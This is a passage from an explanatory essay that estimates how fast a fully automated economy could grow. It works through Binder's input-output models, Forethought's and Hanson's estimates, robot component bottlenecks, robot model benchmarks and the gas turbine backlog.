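The average lag is about half the building time, because some materials arrive at the start and others just before the plant opens. Most factories take one or two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder's main table uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. In a later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gives each industry its own lag, with extra time for difficult plants such as chip factories, and gets a similar result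 of 0.68. But he assumes there that AGI removes all waiting for permits, and he counts the time needed to make a turbine but not the time customers wait for one, although both kinds of delay can last for years.

The combined table also includes only a mild version of the energy problem. Its third row gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year on the emergency schedule, whereas a complete switch to solar and batteries gives 0.45 before any lags. Lags reduce the table's rate from 0.70 to 0.59. In the one-industry formula, a lag that produces the same fall would reduce 0.45 to about 0.40, and the economy would double every 1.7 years. Binder likewise says that electrification at today's costs would bring doubling times closer to two years than one.

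All these rates assume that people consume nothing. For the last row of the table, Binder uses a standard model of saving:

growth rate = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

This time *r* is the fastest rate the economy could sustain after lags. The discount rate *ρ* measures how much less people care about the future than the present, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. With *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.5, an *r* of 0.59 gives 0.33, about the same as the figure in the table. Estimates of *η* mostly lie between 1 and 2.

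Competition could make owners save more than this. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.80 per year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Countries that feared their neighbours would have a strong reason not to fall behind.

### Two cruder estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reached a similar answer with much less data. One of its methods compares the output of American manufacturing with its capital. In 2022, manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought (the research note prints both figures as billions). At that pace, they would need about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce value equal to their capital. If new capital were used in production immediately, growth would compound and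 the capital would double in about 1.4 years.

This leaves out wear, as well as the power stations and mines that would have to grow alongside the factories. Forethought mentions further problems, such as the time needed to build factories, but expects round-the-clock operation and better management by AI to more than make up for them. Its final estimate is a year or less. The similarity to Binder's result is weaker support than it seems, because Forethought got the idea for this method from Binder and a colleague.

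The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder gets six weeks from a similar calculation, mainly because he uses a price of $30,000.

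Forethought does not treat this payback time as a doubling time, because the price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of a factory that might make robots for ten years. For the number of robots to double in one year, the factories would have to double too, and each new robot would have to cover ten times as much of their cost, or five times as much if doubling took two years. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, which would nearly cover the higher cost even if factories accounted for the robot's entire price. Forethought first lengthens its estimate to one or two years, then brings it back to about one because AI would also make the robots cheaper to build.

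### Why Hanson expected monthly doubling

Hanson gives a much faster figure in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where he says factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. He thinks the whole economy might double every month or so if machines could replace almost all workers, because a shortage of labour would no longer limit growth.

He reaches the same figure from history. He estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years when humans were foragers, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth therefore became 250 times as fast with the change to farming, and about a further 67 times as fast with the change to industry. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. This projection rests on only two earlier changes, so it is weak evidence of what robots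 and factories could do.

Hanson's claim about factories is easier to check, because Binder calculated payback times by industry for a later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The calculation excludes capital that exists only to serve human workers. The payback time is about 19 days for machine shops and about 29 days for makers of machine tools, so Hanson is right about some factories. But the electricity industry would take 1.6 years if power came from solar panels. As with the machine works in the two-industry example, a factory grows much faster when another industry supplies its power. Binder's figure covers the whole supply chain rather than only the quickest part, which is all that Hanson's applies to.

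Binder counts a 2001 paper by Hanson, on machines that could do every task, among the estimates in line with doubling in about a year, so some of Hanson's own work may also be closer to Binder's estimate than to monthly doubling. With present methods, a doubling time of one to two years is better supported, and monthly doubling would need very different machines.

### What Binder takes for granted

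Binder's whole calculation depends on the assumption of full automation, but only in the industries that make, mine, build and power things. The growth rate does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right. Even a few tasks that still need people could hold production back once it had grown far enough.

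He also assumes that the research is already done, so that robots have good enough hands and AI can run a steel mill. The doubling time excludes the years it takes to reach that point and the several years in which the economy would shift from its present mix of industries to the fastest-growing mix.

The tables are less reliable for this purpose than Leontief's success with steel might suggest. He projected five years ahead for an economy that still made roughly the same things, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy devotes sixteen times as large a share of output to machinery as today's. The official records also give capital for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so Binder has to give every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output. An error in the ratio for machinery would matter far more in his economy than in today's.

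Finally, Binder's result is about physical output, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about GDP. If steel became very cheap, its output could double while its share of GDP fell, so physical output could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

### Would there be enough chips?

Chip factories are among the hardest plants to build, and Binder's averages could hide how much capital they need. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) that ASML's best lithography machines will be the main limit on AI computing by 2030. He thinks they could hold the world to about 200 gigawatts of it a year.

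Whether that would be a shortage depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's servers use about 12 kilowatts each, so 200 gigawatts would run nearly 17 million of them. At 130 workers per server, they could replace over two billion people, and the chip industry could supply that many more servers every year. If replacing each worker took ten times the computing, the servers could replace about 220 million people, still more than the US workforce. At a hundred times, near the top of Carlsmith's range, they could replace 22 million, and chips would probably limit growth from the beginning.

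Builders could partly make up for long construction times by starting more chip plants earlier. They would still need enough lithography machines, and computing capacity could not compound if the yearly supply of those machines stayed fixed. At Binder's central estimate, chips look more likely to slow the later doublings than the first few.

### Who would buy it all?

If factories doubled their output every year, people would soon have all the goods, such as cars, that they could use, and there would seem to be no reason to build more factories.

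An automated sector would be its own main customer, so it could grow for a while without selling more to the public. But its owners would still need a reason to keep expanding. Binder points out that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves a lot of unmet demand, but people who had lost their wages to robots could buy the goods only if they had another source of income.

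Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. At that pace, output would reach ten times today's level, or 3.3 doublings, in five and a half years. Growth beyond that would depend on people wanting things that hardly anybody has now, or on governments wanting weapons, since demand for weapons in an arms race has no obvious limit.

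## The first years, when the old economy must build the new one

An economy can double every year or two only if it already makes the right things, but today's makes mostly consumer goods and services. Machinery is only about 1% of American output, far below its share in the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and the machine tools that could make more of it are also scarce. Even if robots could do every factory job tomorrow, the old economy would first have to build the robots, the power stations and most of the early plants.

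### A seed paid for by the old economy

A simple model of Binder's gives a feel for the delay. Suppose investors divert a fixed share *f* of a country's yearly output *Y* into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital *K* grows by *gK* a year through its own reinvestment, where *g* is the self-reproduction rate, and by another *fY* a year from outside. If it starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is:

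*K*(*t*) = (*fY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

Suppose also that the old economy stays the same size. Total output has then doubled once the automated sector produces *Y* a year as well. If producing one unit a year takes *v* units of capital, this happens when *K* reaches *vY*, so:

years until total output doubles = ln(1 + *gv*/*f*) / *g*

With *v* at 3, the formula gives these times:

| Share of output diverted | Years if *g* = 0.6 | Years if *g* = 0.3 |
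|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Binder's own results fit the middle column, at about five years if investors divert 13% of output and about twelve if they divert 0.1%. The share diverted matters surprisingly little, because a small initial investment also compounds. At a growth rate of 0.6, cutting the share tenfold adds less than four years. Halving the growth rate adds only 2.4 years if the share is 13%, but more than ten years if it is 0.1%.

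Private investment in the United States is about 18% of GDP, and about 13% of GDP goes into physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. That 13% is the most that could be diverted to the automated sector. If all of it were diverted, nobody would be replacing old trucks and roofs, and the old economy would shrink instead of staying the same size. Diverting 3% of GDP would be less disruptive and would double output in just under seven years.

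Setting *v* to 3 errs in the other direction, making the wait too long. A sector that grows at 0.6 by reinvesting everything must produce at least 0.6 units a year from each unit of capital, so it would match the old economy with capital of only 1.7*Y*. At a 13% share, using 1.7 instead of 3 shortens the wait from 4.5 years to 3.6.

### Industry by industry

The seed model treats output as money that can buy any kind of machine, but some output, such as haircuts, cannot be used to build turbines. Binder therefore built a second model from the 2017 input-output tables, which divides the economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how hard to run each industry and where to install new equipment. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. The planner must also keep supplying households with everything they buy today and leave foreign trade unchanged,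 so only the remaining output is available for expansion.

The planner's ultimate goal makes little difference to what gets built first. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in fifteen years would still begin with machinery, steel and power, and turn to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey will detour to reach a fast road whatever the destination.

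In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer to double, and energy utilities take longest. They are already a large part of the economy, so redirecting other industries can expand them less, and power stations need a lot of capital. Almost everything uses energy, so Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

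If plants run day and night and new ones start work immediately, energy output doubles in 2.4 years, again in another 1.4, and a third time in another 1.1. By then the economy has almost reached its fastest-growing mix. At present working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

Construction delays and household spending lengthen these times. In the next table, plants run day and night, and people consume whatever the economy does not invest.

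| Share of output invested | Average construction lag | First doubling of energy (years) | Second doubling (further years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 3.3 |

Binder thinks four to five years is the most plausible range for the first doubling. That already assumes high investment, since even 30% of GDP is well above the 18% that now goes into private investment. At 20%, the first doubling takes nearly six years even without lags. Investing more than about 70% hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Households also could not get richer straight away. The model has no solution if all consumption must start rising in the first year, because several industries already send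 all their spare output to consumers.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* finds, in a later and faster version of the calculation, that even completely free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Binder's model generously assumes a planner who never makes a mistake, whereas real investors would overbuild in some industries and neglect others. It also starts with robots and automated building methods that already work well. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a sceptic expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots, but Binder's model has hundreds of millions by the eighth year. According to an introduction to a repost of Forethought's interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion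 is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism of the transition model, which shows how quickly the equipment could multiply if people wanted it to. Real economies would probably be slower, though they might be sped up by the fact that firms would probably have started shifting towards automation and capital goods before AGI arrived.

### Why old buildings are little help

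The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, and much of it would be no use to a rapidly growing automated sector. Tearing some of it down for materials looks like an easy way to speed up that sector's growth.

Binder tested this by letting the planner demolish any asset and recover a fraction of what went into it. A car factory's building, for example, would save some construction work elsewhere, whether the planner converted or scrapped it. Even when the planner could recover an unrealistically large fraction, energy output doubled only a few months sooner.

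Most of the existing capital stock makes things that people still want, so demolishing it would lower living standards. The surplus is largely in housing, shops, commercial property and hospitals, which contain little of the machinery needed to build new industry. A block of flats, for example, has plenty of concrete and wiring but no turbines or rolling mills. Asking households to delay buying cars and refrigerators would also achieve little, because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

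Forethought is more optimistic about reuse. It expects that converting existing factories will speed up robot building, and thinks better technology will have made new factories cheaper by the time robot makers need them. The two views are partly compatible, because Forethought is counting robots and Binder is counting energy. A converted car plant might produce humanoid robots fairly soon, since they use much the same sorts of parts as cars, but it would not generate any electricity.

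The idle time in existing factories is probably worth more than the buildings. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) reports that American manufacturers ran at 75.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization* defines capacity as the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough materials. Using all of it would raise manufacturing output by about 32%. Any further increase would take extra shifts, new equipment or better methods.

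### People working under AI direction

AI may learn to plan and manage factories before robots have hands good enough to work in them. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill therefore describe a stage in which AI directs human workers, before the stage in which machines reproduce themselves.

Forethought's research note describes a scenario in which workers wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch what they do and advise each of them in real time. The AI also uses the data to improve the whole factory's methods and coordinate large projects. Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI take up manual work. This arrangement could start relatively early because people would do the physical work, although regulation and workers' willingness to take orders from an AI would affect how fast it spread.

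Forethought estimates that physical output might rise about tenfold at this stage:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Forethought's basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | In two studies of individual output, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 or 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
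| More manual workers | 2 | People move over from cognitive work |

Multiplied together these make 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

Forethought's note bases its figure for workers on the assumption that productivity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. One reader, David Manheim, objected that the estimate could be much too low if a few people are many times better than average. Another, Benjamin Todd, replied that the studies he had seen usually found a normal distribution, except in fairly elite knowledge work. His reply seems reasonable for factory and building work, where the pace of the line or the crane limits what even a brilliant worker can do.

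Multiplying the factors is harder to defend. A firm may be three times as productive partly because it hires the best people, in which case the first two factors count the same gain twice. It may also have better machines, which an AI cannot supply by advising workers. Forethought partly allows for this by using a less extreme comparison for firms than for workers, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a much smaller gain. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and only about a third of that gap comes from problems AGI could plausibly fix, such as poor management or lack of education. Closing that third would raise output by around 17%.

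More workers would also have to share the same equipment. As an approximation, economists often assume that, with equipment fixed, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of labour's share of income, which is about 0.6. Twice as many workers, each twice as effective, would supply four times the labour and raise output by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. The 17% gain from better management would bring this to 2.7. Using Forethought's full threefold gain for firms instead would bring it to only 6.9. This is a rough check, since nobody fitted the formula to such large changes, but a tenfold rise looks too high without a lot of new machinery.

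The extra workers may also be hard to find. Another reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and suspected that many people who lost office jobs would rather live on benefits than work in a factory.

A much smaller gain could still shorten the transition if it came in the machinery industry. That industry is so small that moving roughly one in every hundred workers into it would about double its staff. AI could train and supervise the newcomers on night shifts that machine makers cannot fill today. The equipment would then run for more hours while it was scarce.

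### A boom for existing suppliers

Replacement would therefore begin with very large purchases from the existing economy. Binder expects that if AGI arrived today, capital would pour into robots, automated factories and computer chips. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, giving idle or half-used factories good reason to produce more. He thinks factory employment could plausibly rise during the boom.

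The seed model gives a rough estimate of how long the automated sector would depend on such purchases. The sector's own additions to its capital, *gK*, overtake the contribution from outside, *fY*, after 0.693/*g* years, which is one doubling time, or about 14 months at a growth rate of 0.6. This time does not depend on *f*, so a larger budget makes the sector bigger but not independent any sooner. In the first year, with 13% of output diverted, outsiders provide nearly three-quarters of the new capital. By the time total output has doubled, they have provided only about a fifth of the sector's capital.

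Fourteen months is probably too short, because the model assumes the sector makes the right mix of goods from its first day, with no missing parts or construction delays. In the 71-industry model, the sector takes several years to reach that mix. During that time, a maker of turbines or machine tools would have more orders than ever, even as its share of total output began to fall. Governments would also have some influence, since they could restrict sales of those machines or refuse permission for the plants.

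For the first few years, the diffusion camp would be right about how AI reaches physical production, because investors would still need suppliers, sites and grid connections. The replacement camp would be right if the equipment investors bought went into plants that could soon make the same equipment themselves. Machinery orders would also rise with ordinary automation, so to tell the two apart it would help to know what the new plants made, and whether they sold it to the public or used it to build more plants.

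### The modelled path and Christiano's test

Christiano's test was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found such cases only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

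With present production methods, Binder's path passes the test comfortably. If the economy invests half its output and construction lags average six months, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. It never doubles in one year, because with six-month lags even the fastest-growing mix takes longer than that. However, the test concerns the whole world, and the model covers only the United States, which produces about a quarter of world GDP. If American output doubled and other countries' output did not change, world output would rise by only about a quarter.

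The result could change if the automated sector grew faster. When AI output adds to a steady human economy, the dividing line is close to a tripling of AI output every year, as in the example from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. That is a continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Binder's estimate for present methods is well below this. But once producers choose methods that suit cheap robot labour, *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects a maximum rate of 1 to 2 a year, and most of that range is above the dividing line.

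The commenter who supplied that example put the chance of failing the test at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, with nearly all of that probability in scenarios close to the boundary. The same comment lists several factors that would make growth more gradual than the example implies, including that people and AI would produce more together than separately and that capital would grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour. In Binder's transition model, the delay from slower capital growth means that energy output takes several years to double, even if machines can already do every job.

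## How fast robots, factories and power supply are being built

Manufacturers are building more humanoid robots every year, and makers of power equipment have more orders from AI data centres than they can fill. Their output gives some idea of how fast the first stage of the transition could go, although today's manufacturers lack the capable robots and faultless planner in Binder's transition model.

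### How many robots the world makes

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly one for every 2,000 robot vacuum cleaners and other wheeled robots. This estimate comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI on how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

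| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots, and does not model superintelligent AI directing the work. It therefore describes the period before an automated sector could speed up its own growth.

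The six-month doubling time for humanoids is probably a poor guide to the future. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots cannot yet do much useful work. If the trend continued to 2031, factories would be making about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider speculative. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges. Factories have used robotic arms for decades and buy them steadily, but sales grew faster in the 2010s when China expanded its manufacturing.

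### What happened when governments wanted weapons

The Epoch study looks mainly at wars for evidence of how industry responds to a sudden jump in demand. The next table shows how many times larger output became each year, before and after the jump. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
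| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take the usual speed-up to be a 1.4 to 2.2 times increase in the annual growth factor, and apply it to robots. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, the speed-up would raise annual output growth from 2.5-fold to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years, factories would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

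The result depends heavily on which cases count as comparable. Output would reach only about 5 million a year with the speed-up for drones, but more than 300 million with the speed-up for rubber. Rubber is a bad model because the industry started from near zero and took four years to build, even with government money. The drone figure looks too low, because makers of these drones went from small workshops to producing over 2 million a year without conventional factories, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 32% a year.

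Converted car factories produced many of the wartime vehicles. In early 1942 the US government stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed buildings, machine tools and trained workers. Carmakers still had to strip out their assembly lines and install new ones. Today, too, having a building already in place saves only the easier part of making a factory. Engineers still have to install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train people to run it. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from petrol to electric vehicles.

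These cases could overstate what a robot boom would achieve, because a government at war can order whole industries to change products. A robot maker in peacetime would have to outbid carmakers for their plants or persuade them that robots were a better business. Investors might also be wary, since weapons output collapsed as soon as the orders stopped. On the other hand, a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than any product in the table, so manufacturers would have more money and stronger reasons to solve each problem quickly. Wartime managers also had no AI to plan production or train new staff, though AI would help less in the first year, when companies would still be waiting for factories to open.

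### Factories and gears

In China a new factory can open in as little as six to nine months, though ten to twelve is normal. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. A similar project takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months in the United States, so conversion saves much more time in the West than in China.

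Political decisions could limit how much American buyers benefit from China's lead. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds.

To estimate how many factories a large expansion would need, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant owned by the American robot maker Agility. It covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to produce 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that output, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet of factory, equivalent to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

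That is a small workforce for such a large industry, but the estimate relies on a target that RoboFab is far from meeting. The plant currently makes at most about 500 robots a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would take over 250 plants the size of the one in Texas. The staffing estimate could also be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 across 110 million square feet. Larger plants should use both space and workers more efficiently. Even 800,000 workers would be few compared with the number of people whose jobs the robots could do.

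Parts are a tighter limit than floor space. For each component, the Epoch study divides the world's yearly production by the number that one robot needs:

robots per year = yearly production of the part / parts per robot

A shortage of precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, limits how many humanoid robots can be built. Reducers trade a small motor's speed for enough force to lift a heavy leg. Each humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs, and manufacturers make about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. Cameras are not a constraint, since factories make 7 billion a year.

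| Component | Humanoids per year if robots took the whole supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

So present supply could support about 30 times the 2025 output of humanoids, but only if nobody else bought any reducers. Complicated hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot. If the extra reducers were all strain wave gears, which suit small spaces such as fingers, the 12 million made each year would supply only about 210,000 humanoids.

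Robots may not need such hands for most work. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of test tasks says he underestimated what machines could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both without one.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips. Their parts have to be accurate to micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factories do not need clean rooms. Existing plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030. Denain and Rivière think output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times if demand soared, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

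### What this allows by 2030

With demand again jumping at the end of 2027, much of 2028 would go on building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed production. The study gives these yearly rates for the end of 2030:

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | Over 20 million |
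| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The range for humanoids is lower than the one based on wartime growth because it allows for delays in getting factories and gears. It can also be used to check Binder's transition model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. If humanoid output reached 10 million a year by the end of the third year and doubled in the fourth, factories would have made roughly that many by then. This puts Binder's robot numbers near the top of what looks plausible without help from the robots themselves. His numbers also cover only the United States, while Epoch's cover the world.

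If humanoids were able to do the work, and each did as much as four full-time employees (Binder's assumption), a year's production of ten million could replace 40 million workers.

### What robots can do now

Google DeepMind released its latest robot model in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and written instructions into movement. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers for the production line. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

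The robots did real work on a working factory line, but it is hard to tell how useful they were. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. It is also unclear what counted as a success. If the 96% refers to single brackets, a robot would fill a container of ten correctly only about two times in three, and somebody would have to check the rest.

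Tasks that need dexterous fingers are harder. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports DeepMind's own results for the previous version. The robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, 44% at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The models practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, where they could use the notes and code they had kept from practice. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on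 a conveyor in all ten attempts. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

The best models are improving quickly on physical robots too. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). The newer model could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

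Speed and cost are further behind. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes another test with real robots, in which the best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each one it completes takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, while a worker on $30 an hour earns $15 in that time. Binder's central estimate allows only about $3,300 for servers per worker replaced, enough for fewer than 30 tasks at these prices.

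Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' robot models, calculates that if progress since September continued for another year, the best system would finish nine in ten of these tasks, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. But three months is a short period from which to project a year, and at the slower pace of the past two years, the system would finish about a quarter. Even at the faster pace, computing would cost $240 an hour, eight times the worker's wage, so robots that relied on such models would need much cheaper computing before they could replace many people.

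### The data-centre boom and the wait for turbines

AI companies' demand for data centres already resembles the demand shock in the robot study. Data-centre developers have plenty of reason to build quickly, but they have to buy power equipment from established manufacturers. The boom is therefore a real-world test of how much a fast-growing industry depends on its suppliers.

Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make more than 70% of gas turbines, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. A Siemens sales executive said in April 2026 that the company had received more orders in 18 months, mostly from data-centre developers, than in the previous two decades (Argus, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026). New customers now wait about five years for delivery, according to a Mitsubishi executive interviewed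 in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

It does not take five years to build a turbine. Most of the wait comes from the orders ahead in the queue:

years until delivery = orders outstanding / yearly output

A manufacturer that completes 100 turbines a year and has 500 on order will quote five years, whether each turbine takes three months or two years to build. GE Vernova's figures fit this explanation. Its orders and reservations reached 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 125 by the end of the year, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). Arkolith's *GE Vernova's 116 GW Backlog Tests AI Power Demand* reports that the company plans to make 20 gigawatts a year by the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At those rates it would deliver 116 gigawatts by about the start of 2031.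 That matches the delivery date the energy writer Jaffe (2026) gives for new orders, so the queue alone can account for the wait.

The date also depends on the expansion going to plan. Jaffe reports that GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the quarter and signed agreements for another 20. If it kept shipping at that pace, clearing the queue would take nearly ten years.

The two kinds of delay would affect an automated sector differently. While the sector still bought its turbines, it would have to join the queue or pay someone for an earlier place. Paying would get it turbines sooner but would not increase the world's supply. Once it made its own turbines, only the manufacturing time would remain. Because Binder leaves out the queue, his model is probably too optimistic about the first few years.

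The supply of gas turbines has not grown quickly despite high prices. The law firm Foley, using figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts global orders at 110 gigawatts against a manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70, and says turbine prices have risen 195% since 2019. GE Vernova's plans would increase its output by 50% over about four years. At that pace, output would take almost seven years to double, whereas the whole energy supply doubles in four to five years in Binder's most plausible cases. Patel forecasts up to 200 gigawatts of new AI computing a year by 2030. If gas supplied all the power, each year's additions would require about three years' output from every turbine maker in the world.

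Some of this slowness may be due to caution. A company that tripled its capacity to clear its backlog of orders could be left with idle plants afterwards, as arms makers were when wars ended. An automated sector that kept doubling would place larger and longer-term orders, which would reduce that risk.

Other obstacles are physical. Foley reports shortages of specialised workers and delays in hot-section parts, the blades and other components that burning gas heats directly. Transformers, which change the electricity's voltage, have separate delays. The turbine is also only part of a power station's cost. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, while Energy Central puts the cost of a new combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, at nearly $2,800 per kilowatt. Cheaper turbines could therefore cut the cost of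 such a plant by at most about a fifth.

People still do the skilled work in turbine factories, so the boom does not show how fast these suppliers could grow if AGI ran them. Robots that could cast and inspect blades would ease the labour shortage. Siemens Energy already runs its plants around the clock, so robots working at night would add less output there than Binder's emergency schedule suggests. Even a fully automated workforce would need more casting furnaces and machine tools before it could make many more turbines at those plants.

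## Tasks that machines cannot yet do

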